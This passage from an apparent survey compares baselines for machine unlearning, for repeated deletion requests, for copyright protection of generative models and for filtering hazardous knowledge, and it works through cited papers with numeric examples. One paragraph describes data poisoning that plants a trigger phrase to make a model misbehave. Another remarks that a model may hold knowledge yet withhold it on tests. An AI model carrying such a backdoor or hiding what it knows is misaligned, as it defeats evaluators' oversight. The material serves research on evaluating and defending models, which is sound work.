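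Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to delete 1 per cent of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to make the deleted answers less likely. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced deleted answers word for word, including the statement that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The forget-quality test did not detect this because it used paraphrases of the answers. With the original answers, the score fell to −31.05.

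A score of −5.03 still fails the usual 5 per cent threshold, which corresponds to −1.3, but the improvement misleads anyone who compares methods by how far they raise the score. TOFU uses the right baseline here. The problem comes from measuring the distance from it with only one wording of each answer.

Other evaluations drop the retrained model from some or all of their measures. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers used TOFU's questions but counted a deletion as successful if the model stopped giving the reference answer. MUSE, a test based on news articles and books, compares models with a retrained one when it measures privacy leakage, but for memorised text and facts it treats less overlap with the original as better. RWKU, which covers knowledge about real people, has no retrained model. Such scores favour methods that suppress an answer, but suppressed answers often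 return. Researchers have recovered them by rephrasing the question, asking in another language, fine-tuning the model briefly or storing its parameters at lower precision.

### Measuring the distance to the retrained model

Cho and colleagues call their own measure *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence* (FADE). The evaluator gives both models the same question, samples many answers from each and adds two averages:

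- over the retrained model's answers, the average of log(p_retrained / p_unlearned)
- over the unlearned model's answers, the average of log(p_unlearned / p_retrained)

Here p is the probability that a model gives to an answer. Identical models score zero, and there is no upper limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retrained model asked for a stranger's job says "dentist" 59 per cent of the time, says "chemist" 40 per cent of the time, and declines to answer 1 per cent of the time. An unlearned model with the shares of the two jobs reversed has a FADE of about 0.15. An unlearned model that declines 99 per cent of the time and gives each job half a per cent of the time has a FADE of about 9. The second model discloses less, but it is further from the baseline because the retrained model, which never saw the data, usually guesses.

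Cho and colleagues tested five deletion methods on TOFU. All five left the model further from a retrained model than retrained models with different seeds were from each other. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained baseline as deletion went on. Direct preference optimisation and negative preference optimisation often levelled off far from that baseline.

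The researchers found the same problem when they removed artistic styles from an image generator. In the table, a high percentage means that a separate classifier rarely recognised Van Gogh's style in images generated from prompts for that style.

| Model | Images not recognised as Van Gogh | FADE from a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before deletion | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
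| After EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| After ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| After SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| After SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

The classifier's counts for EDiff and ESD almost perfectly match those for a retrained model, but all four methods produced models that were further from the retrained model than the original was. A model retrained without Van Gogh's paintings consistently generates images in another recognisable style across seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD produce images with hardly any style. An observer can therefore work out what the developer deleted, which may defeat the purpose if the deletion was meant to be private.

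A larger FADE can reflect damage to the model as well as leftover knowledge, because the definition of unlearning requires counting both. After gradient ascent on the 10 per cent task, for example, the model answered a question by repeating the word "narratives", which is very different from the baseline but reveals nothing about the deleted author. Someone worried only about disclosure therefore needs another test as well. For image generators, the figures are also approximate, because Cho and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the models' errors in removing noise from images.

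### Testing the metrics themselves

To find out which metrics evaluators can trust, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 in *OpenUnlearning*, using models whose training history they knew. They trained 30 models on data that included the TOFU forget set in various forms, such as biographies or paraphrases, and 30 on similar data without it. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the forget set. The "separation" column below shows the probability that a metric does so for a randomly chosen pair of models, one from each group, so a metric no better than chance would score 0.5.

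They also tested whether a metric's result holds after the model is changed. In one test, they rounded the parameters of unlearned models to 4 bits, which adds no information, and rated a metric lower if it then detected more knowledge than before. In the other, they trained both unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. If an unlearned model's score recovered twice as much as a retrained model's, they rated the metric 0.5, because it had apparently missed knowledge that the unlearned model still had.

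| Metric | Separation | After rounding | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of a text the model needs to complete the rest) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the reference answer) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| MinK (a test of whether a text was in the training data) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

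The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, separates the two groups best but does badly after relearning. Extraction strength has the best overall result. No metric does well in every column. All the results come from a single billion-parameter model and a single forgetting task, so the ranking might differ for other models or tasks.

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight deletion methods and scored a retrained model alongside them. On their memorisation scale, where a higher score means that less knowledge remains, the retrained model scored 0.31 and six methods scored higher. A developer who aimed only to maximise forgetting would have preferred GradDiff, which scored 0.97. But GradDiff's privacy score was 0.003, compared with 1.00 for the retrained model, because it behaved so differently from a model that had never seen the data. SimNPO came first overall with a memorisation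 score of 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's.

The comparison also has limits. Dorna and colleagues found that combining the scores in other ways produced very different rankings. They also tuned each method using only measures that do not need a retrained model, since a developer would not normally have one. Proxy measures therefore determined which version of each method was compared with the retrained model.

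### What the word "unlearning" should cover

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues blame much of this confusion on terminology. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Researchers also use the term for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling a model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training a model to refuse, and filtering its answers. Yoon and colleagues consider these methods useful but want them called something else, such as suppression, editing or alignment, and judged by their own standards.

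A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film versions. Someone has to decide which of these to include, and cannot do so by looking at the training data, because the request is about what the model should say. A request to delete 300 listed documents requires no such decision. Tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP are closer to the Stephen King request, since they measure whether a model can still answer questions on a subject.

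The narrower definition is more demanding in one respect, because it covers *derived capabilities*, which are skills that a model gained from the forget set and can apply to new material. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later delete it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model solves 60 per cent of new problems and a model retrained without the data solves 45 per cent. Proper unlearning should lower the score to about 45 per cent. A model that only refuses the problems in the deleted data would still solve 60 per cent of new ones, so the developer would keep the benefit of the data.

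In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Checking whether the model can recite those examples would miss this harmful behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments with several attacks and model types in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it. They recommend testing derived capabilities on new tasks and always comparing the results with those of a retrained model, since unlearning should not remove a skill that the retrained model also has.

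Some researchers prefer to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues can accept this if each qualifier has its own baseline and evidence. Dorna and colleagues already include both kinds of task in one benchmark collection, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose adding the term "untraining". The label matters less than whether researchers test for deletion when they promise it.

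A more practical objection is that retraining a very large model for each request is expensive, and the original data or training code may no longer be available. Yoon and colleagues answer that retraining is still the right standard for this claim, and that developers who cannot meet it, even through a disclosed substitute, should claim something weaker. This is a reasonable rule for research papers, but it does less for a person whose data is in a very large model, because the strongest available evidence of deletion may come from a much smaller model.

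Others argue that if the danger is that users will extract private data or unsafe instructions, it is enough for the model to reliably withhold them. Yoon and colleagues agree where disclosure is the only concern. But withholding is hard to guarantee if a rephrased question can bring the answer back, and it does not address the complaint that the developer benefits from data it had no right to use.

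The retrained model may also be the wrong target. In the example of the author's father, retrained models invented professions with some confidence, whereas a user would probably be better off with "I don't know". A retrained model may also give the deleted answer if the same information appears in the retain set. *Forget Unlearning* shows that even retraining may fail to keep a deleted record private when people decide what to delete after seeing published models. Yoon and colleagues reply to the points about invented and repeated answers that unlearning guarantees only that the influence of particular data is removed, not that the model will answer truthfully or withhold the information. On that view, a person who wants a model never to mention them needs a separate commitment about its outputs, even if the developer retrains it perfectly.

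## Repeated deletions: two rival baselines

Developers keep receiving deletion requests after they answer the first one. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, emails researchers when participants withdraw. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) cites one such email and treats deletion as a stream of requests. Its baseline after each request is a model trained from scratch without any of the data deleted so far, and most later work with proved guarantees uses the same baseline. Benarroch and colleagues instead propose a baseline of what would have happened if only the latest group to leave had never been in the data. After twenty requests, switching baselines can turn a meaningless guarantee into a strong one without changing the model.

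### Two histories

Let G₁, G₂, … be the groups of records that the developer deletes from the full dataset D, one group per request. A group may be a single record or everything one person contributed. D_r is the data that remains after r requests. The developer trains once, then updates the model after each request using only the current model and the remaining data:

Θ₀ ~ Train(D), then Θ_r ~ Update_r(Θ_{r−1}, D_r)

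The *cumulative-deletion baseline* for request r is Train(D_r). The *counterfactual sequential baseline* starts from Train(D \ G_r) and applies Update₁ through Update_r. It excludes G_r throughout and carries out the earlier deletions as they actually happened.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo leave in that order. When Cleo leaves, the cumulative baseline is a fresh model trained on everyone except those three. The counterfactual baseline is a model trained on everyone except Cleo, then updated for Ann's request, Ben's request and an empty request in place of Cleo's. If the updates failed to remove every trace of Ann, the counterfactual baseline also contains traces of her, so a guarantee based on this baseline allows the real model to keep them.

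### Answering a request by doing nothing

A developer who trained a model with differential privacy can meet a single deletion request without changing the model. If G₁ is one unit of privacy, the datasets D and D \ G₁ are neighbours. Differential privacy therefore already limits how far the model trained on D can differ, in distribution, from one trained without G₁, as approximate unlearning requires.

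Benarroch and colleagues note that doing nothing in response to a deletion request may be unacceptable if the request is meant to give people control over their data. The developer also loses accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever requests deletion. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues pointed out that to cover a stream of deletions under the cumulative baseline, the developer needs a guarantee for groups and usually has to choose the group size before training.

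### Twenty deletions at ε = 0.5

Suppose a model has ε = 0.5 per person and δ = 0, and 20 people leave one after another while the developer never updates the model. The cumulative baseline compares the model with one trained without any of the 20, so the general bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The counterfactual baseline compares it, for each person, with a model trained without that person alone, so the bound remains 0.5.

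| | All 20 people missing | One person missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on ε | 10 | 0.5 |
| Largest ratio between probabilities | about 22,000 | about 1.65 |
| An outcome with a 1 in 100,000 chance under the baseline can really have a chance of | 22% | 0.00165% |
| A 50% suspicion that the missing data was used can rise to | 99.995% | 62% |
| A 1% suspicion can rise to | 99.6% | 1.6% |

Both columns describe the same model. Benarroch and colleagues object that the cumulative baseline gives an artificial advantage to the first person who leaves. That person gets a bound of 0.5 and the twentieth gets 10, although the model has not changed and the twentieth person's record is no more exposed than the first's. To keep the combined bound at 0.5, the developer would have had to train with ε = 0.025 per person, which requires much more noise.

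The objection is convincing if each person wants to know only what the model reveals about them, but weaker if someone wants to know what it reveals about the deleted data as a whole. The 20 separate bounds of 0.5 do not combine into one bound of 0.5 for all the deleted data. Suppose the 20 people were patients of the same surgeon, their records all mention the same complication, and they left for unrelated reasons. The real model could disclose the complication while every individual guarantee holds, as it could with any fact that many records share. A hospital that wanted the surgeon's whole caseload removed would need the cumulative baseline or a single request covering all 20 patients.

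### People who leave together

The counterfactual baseline holds the other deletion requests fixed, which makes sense only if the people who made them would have left anyway. Suppose the head of a small firm withdraws their data, and this leads 19 employees to withdraw theirs. The baseline for the head's data still includes the employees' 19 deletions. But if the head had never contributed data, there would have been no withdrawal to follow and the employees would have stayed, so the baseline doesn't describe the world without the head's data.

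An observer may be able to notice the difference without looking at the model. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the number and sizes of requests are public. If a second request occurs only when a certain person's data was in the training set, and always occurs in that case, an observer can tell from the public record whether the data was there. Adding noise to the model cannot hide this.

Their remedy is to merge dependent requests into one group or, if the requests arrive at different times, to compare the model with a history in which the whole group was absent. This requires more noise. For a long series of equal requests that all depend on one another, their formula gives a noise level about 1.6 times that for independent requests if the developer makes 51 corrective training steps each time, and about 10.6 times with only five steps.

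The proof also requires the developer to keep no old checkpoints or stored gradients that contain traces of deleted records. The developer must also withdraw the previous model whenever it publishes a new one, because someone with both could compare them. A developer of open-weight models can't meet this last condition, since people keep the copies they have downloaded.

### The handwriting experiments

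Benarroch and colleagues tested their algorithm, Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU), on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labelled by writer. They trained a logistic regression on 279,306 digit images from 2,480 writers, using features from a fixed image network. Then they deleted 100 randomly chosen writers one at a time, with ε = 0.5 for each. CoSU handles each deletion request by taking a few training steps on the remaining data and adding noise in proportion to the size of the request.

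| Method | Steps per request | Accuracy before any request | Average accuracy over the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 88.4% | 88.3% (after the last request) |
| CoSU, 51 steps | 51 | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| CoSU, 5 steps | 5 | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Differential privacy, sized for the largest writer | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% |

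CoSU's advantage over differential privacy was larger when the guarantee was stricter. At ε = 0.25, CoSU reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.9 per cent for the better private model. At ε = 1, the two were almost level, at 88.1 and 87.5 per cent. The gap widened when up to three writers' deletions were merged into one request. CoSU with 51 steps kept at least 86 per cent accuracy, while the private model sized in advance for the largest possible group fell to about 58 per cent.

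Another comparison used 50 single-record deletion requests and included older methods that certify against the cumulative baseline. Descent-to-Delete, one of these methods, needed about 340 steps per request to reach the accuracy that CoSU reached with five, though the two methods provide different guarantees. Its step count rose only from 339 to 344 over the 50 requests, so most of the gap comes from a fixed number of steps the method requires, not from accumulated deletions. Accumulation matters more for Langevin Unlearning, whose step count grew by about 474 with each request and soon exceeded that of retraining.

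The experiments are also far from the setting where developers most need a substitute for retraining. At the reported speed, 200 steps on the full dataset take about five seconds on a laptop. The proofs cover only smooth training objectives with a single, well-defined minimum, which rules out the usual training of large neural networks.

### Testing what an attacker can detect

To check the guarantee, Benarroch and colleagues simulated an attacker who must decide whether a user's data was deleted or was never there. The attacker knows every other record and sees the final model's parameters. They produced 1,024 models for each case, using a smaller set of 200 writers. The user was an artificial worst case with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image.

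They deleted the user's images either in one request or in several, certifying each request as if it were independent of the others. The attacker gives every model a score, and the table shows how many standard deviations separate the average scores in the two cases. The guarantee allows a separation of at most 0.30. The last column is the chance that a model from which the user was deleted scores higher than one that never contained the user, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

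| Requests | Separation (limit 0.30) | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 54.4% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 65.5% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 74.2% |

With eight requests, the separation is about three times the limit. CoSU adds only enough noise for the two images in the current request, while the attacker looks for the combined effect of all 16. The result for two requests is less certain, because its 95 per cent interval (0.28 to 0.46) includes the limit.

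For a real writer with 101 images, the separation never exceeded 0.14, even with eight requests. Ordinary users may therefore have much more protection than was proved, though this was only one writer. But a guarantee is supposed to cover unusual users too, and for them, treating dependent requests as independent is a serious error.

### A world in which the person never made contact

The counterfactual baseline applies an older idea from cryptography to a sequence of models. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) compare two worlds. In the real world, a person gives data to a company and later has it deleted. In the ideal world, that person never communicates with the company. The company is *deletion-compliant* if its memory and everything others have observed are distributed almost identically in both worlds.

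The test applies to much more than trained models. A database that leaves a gap where a file used to be fails it, and so does a company that has sold the data, because the buyer would not have the data in the ideal world. Even a differentially private summary can fail. Suppose a research organisation always computes its summary when the thousandth record arrives, and the person who supplied that record later withdraws. The summary then exists only in the real world. Garg and colleagues solve this by choosing the threshold at random, which lets the organisation leave the summary unchanged when one person withdraws.

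The silent party in the ideal world can represent one person or many, so the framework allows both ways of counting deletions. Garg and colleagues measure error as the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event. They prove that the error for k people who act independently is at most k times the error for one. If the error for one person is at most 0.05, the bound for 20 people is 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

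They also had to restrict how the remaining data can depend on the deleted data. In one of their examples, a company gives a user a pseudonym derived from the user's real name. The user opens another account under that pseudonym and then deletes the original account. The company can still work out the name from the remaining account, but it cannot know that the accounts are connected. The definition excludes such cases by not letting the person who requests deletion pass information to anyone whose data stays.

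In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) object that this baseline combines deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider can tell the data was ever there. They propose a weaker definition without that requirement, so that more kinds of company can show they comply with deletion requests.

### Any baseline that does not depend on the record

Chourasia and Shah's *Forget Unlearning* accepts any random procedure as the baseline, provided that its output does not depend on the deleted record. If people choose their requests without looking at the published models, both the cumulative and the counterfactual baselines qualify. A fixed, untrained model also qualifies, so a developer who answered every request by publishing that model would pass. This would protect the deleted record, although the model would be useless.

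They drop retraining as the standard because deletion requests may depend on what a model has revealed. In their example, a "model" is the sum of the numbers in a dataset, which is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The people in the dataset agree that if the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number will have it deleted, and otherwise everyone with a positive number will. The first dataset sums to −1, so only 2 remains, while the second sums to 1, so only −2 remains. Someone who knows the rule and sees only the final, perfectly retrained model can therefore tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

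More realistically, a published attack might show that a model leaks data about a minority group, and many members of the group might then ask for their data to be deleted. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that when requests depend on the model, the methods themselves can fail, not just their proofs. It gives sequences of requests for which methods with perfect guarantees under requests fixed in advance produce models very different from retrained ones. Definitions that assume fixed requests remain popular, according to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), and CoSU's guarantee makes the same assumption.

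Chourasia and Shah instead protect people whose data remains as well as those whose data is deleted. If each published model is differentially private, it reveals little about any one record, so later requests cannot depend much on that record. Suppose the deletion guarantee is a for fixed requests and the privacy guarantee is b. If people can see p earlier models before choosing their requests, the deletion guarantee becomes a + p·b, measured in Rényi divergence. With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and three visible models, it is 1.6. Chourasia and Shah also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. If an attacker can reliably detect individual records in the models before and after an update, no strong deletion guarantee can hold once requests depend on what the developer has published.

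## Copyright protection: the model without access to the work

A developer may train a model on a novel and still want some assurance that the model will not reproduce it. To prove copying under US law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, so two poets who have never read each other's work may write the same poem without infringing. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines this principle mathematically as *near access-freeness*. The definition compares a model's outputs with those of a model that had no access to the work, but does not specify how the developer obtains the second model.

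### The definition and its bound

A *safe function* assigns to each protected work C a reference model, safe_C, trained without access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

The tolerance k is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. Differential privacy limits changes in both directions, but this definition limits only increases, because producing a passage less often is not infringement. The definition also applies to outputs, not parameters, so a model whose parameters encode the entire training set can satisfy it if the model never produces the protected parts.

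Let V be the set of outputs that are substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs in V gives

p(V | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V | x)

Suppose the safe model produces the passage, or something substantially similar, with probability one in a billion, and k = 20. Since 2^20 is about 1.05 million, the real model's probability of doing so is at most about one in a thousand. That may be acceptable for one user, but a service that answered a million such prompts could produce about a thousand copies without violating the guarantee. With k = 10, the limit would be about one in a million.

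The bound is useful only if the safe model rarely produces the passage. If a user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will probably do so, and the real model may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

### Leaving out one work or splitting the data

The most direct safe function leaves out one work at a time. For each protected work, the developer removes every data point that contains it and retrains the model on the rest, so a dataset with 100,000 protected works would need 100,000 extra models.

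The safe function that takes less compute splits the data into two halves, or *shards*, and trains one model on each. If each protected work is in only one shard, the model trained on the other shard is the safe model for that work, so two models are enough for any number of works.

Using shard models instead of leave-one-out models changes the baseline. A model trained without one work differs from the full model only because of that work. A shard model is also trained without half of the other works, so a large k may reflect ordinary differences between the halves, such as more poetry in one of them.

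### Building a protected model from two shards

Vyas and colleagues combine the two shard models into one that stays close to both. For each possible output, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities. These lower values add up to a total Z, usually less than 1, so the developer divides each by Z to get a probability distribution.

The table adapts one of their examples. The first shard contains a passage from novel A, and the second contains a passage from novel B. Each shard model outputs the passage in its shard half the time, and the two models agree on everything else.

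| Output | First shard model | Second shard model | Lower value | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from A | 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| Passage from B | 1 in a billion | 50% | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| Everything else | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | almost 100% |

The protected model almost never copies, even though both shard models copy constantly. The lower of the two models' probabilities never exceeds either one, so after dividing by Z, the protected model exceeds neither by more than a factor of 1/Z. This gives k = log₂(1/Z), which is about 1 bit here. If the lower values added up to only 0.001, k would be about 10 bits. If the two models had no outputs in common, Z would be zero and the method would not produce a model.

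Computing Z over all possible texts or images is impractical. An alternative is to sample from a model trained on all the data, reject any output whose probability is more than 2^k times its probability under either shard model, and sample again. Vyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 after adding many copies of two other images, which made up about 2 per cent of the resulting training set. With a threshold of 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5 per cent of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

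Even a factor of 2^500 leaves the bound below 2^−7000, because the estimated probability that a safe model would produce any particular image, pixel for pixel, is about 2^−7680. This estimate does not cover slightly altered versions, many of which would also be recognisable.

### Copies in both shards

Suppose the second shard also contains a pirated copy of novel A, and both shard models now recite the passage half the time. The lower value is then 50 per cent, and the protected model recites the passage at least that often. Neither shard model is a safe model for novel A any more, so the calculated k provides no protection for it, even though k may look excellent because the two models agree.

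If a work appears in at most m data points, splitting the data into m + 1 shards ensures that at least one shard lacks it. Seven copies would require eight shards, each with about an eighth of the data. The developer can instead find all the copies and put them in one shard. Both methods require knowing where the work appears, including in quotations and adaptations.

Adaptations are a particular problem because they can carry protected expression from the original. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if the photograph were left out of its training data, because the portraits would still give it some access to the photograph.

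### Influence that copyright permits

Elkin-Koren and colleagues also object that the baseline forbids too much. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, facts and methods free for others to use. It even permits some uses of the expression itself. The US Supreme Court accepted that 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, although the group had copied significant parts of the words and music.

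A model that had never encountered the song would almost never write that parody. If its probability under the safe model were 2^−200 and k were 20, the real model would produce it with probability at most 2^−180. The inequality applies to every output, whether or not it infringes.

Vyas and colleagues reduce this problem by protecting single works instead of an artist's complete output. A model trained without one work can still learn the artist's style from the others, and it can still learn an idea that appears in many books. Protecting single works does not help with lawful uses that depend on one particular work, such as a parody or a detailed plot summary.

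A developer might instead choose a safe model that has seen the song and learned only the permitted uses. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the real model must also stay close to the safe models for all the other protected works. If one of those models has never learned from the song, it gives the parody a very low probability, so the real model must suppress the parody. Every safe model would therefore need to have learned the same permitted uses, and someone would have to decide what those are before training.

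Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that no such formula can replace copyright law, but argues that a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can be stricter than the law. That is a good answer for a developer that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits, but it would not justify using the test in court, because a lawful parody would fail it.

Cohen accepts another legal objection, made by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. On this view, near access-freeness offers no defence once a copy exists, so its legal value lies in making copies rare.

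### Repeated prompts

Near access-freeness limits the output for one prompt at a time. Cohen proves that a user who can send many prompts may recover the entire training set, however small k is.

Suppose the safe model ignores its prompt and returns a random 0 or 1, while the real model, given the number 57, returns the 57th binary digit of its training data. The real model returns the correct digit with probability 1 and the safe model with probability ½. The ratio is 2, so the real model satisfies the definition with k = 1. Yet a user can recover the whole dataset by asking for each digit in turn.

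A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the real model can return the correct digit about 53.6 per cent of the time. A user who repeats each prompt 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will get any given digit wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

No developer would build this model on purpose, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The proof shows that the definition alone does not rule out wholesale copying.

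### Prompts made of unprotected ideas

The two-shard method can fail on a single prompt, even one that contains none of the work's protected expression. Cohen imagines a training method that stores a lookup table from the ideas of each work to its text. Given a description of rhymed advice about setting out in life and facing fear and loneliness, a model trained this way returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

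If the book is in the first shard, the first model returns it with certainty. The second model has no entry for these ideas and generates ordinary text, with perhaps a 10^−30 chance of producing the book by accident. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 10^−30 for the book and zero for everything else, because the first model never produces anything else. Dividing these values by their sum, Z = 10^−30, gives the book a probability of 1.

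This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k vary between prompts. For this prompt k is about 100 bits, so the bound is 2^100 times 10^−30, which is more than 1 and guarantees nothing. A developer who reported only the average k over ordinary prompts would miss the failure.

An experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen discusses, suggests that real models also have this weakness. They attacked an image generator protected by a version of the rejection method. In one case, prompting with a target image's original caption produced an infringing image 0.4 per cent of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.6 per cent. With optimised prompts, the rates were 8.5 per cent and 77.4 per cent. Their filter accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed k, so the original theorem does not apply directly to it.

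### The clean room

Cohen's alternative compares the user's whole interaction with the model, from the first prompt to the finished work. It takes its name from a reverse-engineering practice in which a company gives a team a product's specifications but not the product. If the team has never seen the original, any similarity in its design comes from independent work.

In the counterfactual clean room, the user has the same outside knowledge and follows the same strategy, but the model's training data excludes a protected work and everything derived from it. The user may still own a copy of the excluded work. A user is *β-blameless* if, whichever protected work is excluded, the chance that their finished work is substantially similar to it, or to any other protected work the training data gives no access to, is at most β. Training is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has at most a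 κ chance of copying any protected work in the real world. The comparison covers repeated prompts and prompts built from ideas because both are part of the user's strategy.

Differentially private training meets this definition if no protected work contributes to more than one item in the training data. Cohen calls such a dataset *golden*. If it gives access to N protected works and δ is negligible, the real risk is at most

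κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β

With ε = 2, 10,000 works and β = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 1 in 13,500. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and the same β, it rises to 3 per cent. If β is 10⁻⁶ in that second case, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but has no way to measure β.

Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model is hopeless. Developers could still use the method for fine-tuning. However, if the pretrained model already recites a novel that is not in the fine-tuning data, it also recites the novel in the clean room. A user who unwittingly copies from the novel would then count as blameworthy, and the guarantee would not protect them.

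Blamelessness is also impossible to check, even for the user. Cohen therefore proposes that the developer pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can verify.

### Proposals from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Cohen's proofs in 2026, but researchers continue to use and modify the baseline. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses a single safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, for all works. As a stronger model writes, the method mixes the two models' word probabilities so that the total divergence from the safe model stays within a fixed budget for every prompt. This prevents k from growing without limit on certain prompts, though the budget still applies to each prompt separately.

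The method was tested on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model. At settings that removed at least 75 per cent of the difference in copying between the two models, 53 per cent of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model alone.

The default guarantee is weaker than the original definition because it limits the average of log₂(p/safe) over the model's outputs instead of the maximum. Suppose a model recites a passage 1 per cent of the time, the safe model recites it with probability 2^−1000, and the two otherwise behave alike. The average is about 9.9 bits, so a 10-bit limit on the average allows this model. A 10-bit limit on the maximum would require the model to recite the passage with probability no higher than 2^−990. He and colleagues also offer a version with the stricter limit.

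An open licence does not always make the baseline safe. Cohen points out that a licensed adaptation can contain expression from a work whose owner has not licensed the model to copy it. He and his colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted material, and they do not present the guarantee as proof of non-infringement.

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study a definition that lets a document influence a model's output if the model credits it. When the model does not credit a document, its output must look as if that document had been absent. They prove that a model can satisfy this definition perfectly for each word and still fail it for the whole text. In their example, the model sometimes credits the document only at the second word, and those later credits change which first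 words appear in the uncredited texts.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test of infringement, under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated it without that work. This could cover imitations of style, which copyright currently permits. In one of the paper's simplified models, works are points and a generator can produce anything between them. With works at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, only outputs from 2 to 3 can still be generated no matter which single work is removed. An exact copy of the work at 2 would therefore be lawful under this test, because the generator could still produce it from the other works.

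Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) give the counterfactual a smaller role in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They would ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. Under this approach, a parody would not infringe merely because it could not exist without the original.

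## Dangerous knowledge: the model trained on filtered data

A developer can stop a model from reproducing a novel by leaving the novel out of the training data. Knowledge of how to cause mass harm is spread over many documents, so the developer has to leave out a whole subject, usually by filtering the text before training. Three comparisons can support the claim that the resulting model "does not know" the subject. On questions about the subject, the model may score no better than guessing, well below its *unfiltered counterpart* (a model trained the same way but with the filtered data left in), or the same as a model that never saw the subject.

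### What a low score can mean

The invented example in the first section shows how these comparisons can disagree. Guessing yielded 25 correct answers out of 100, the model retrained without the subject got 30, and the full model got 70. A filtered model that scores 45 is far below the full model but has more knowledge of the subject than the retrained model. A filtered model that scores 25 does no better than guessing and worse than the retrained model, which can work out a few answers from general knowledge. If this difference exceeds the normal variation between runs, something other than ignorance has lowered the score. A score of 30 is not conclusive either, because a model that has the knowledge but withholds most of it could get the same score.

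The comparisons also take different amounts of work. Comparing a model with guessing takes only a test, while comparing it with its counterpart takes a second training run. Comparing it with a model that never saw the subject would require removing every trace of the subject from the training data, so in practice researchers use a model trained on carefully filtered data instead.

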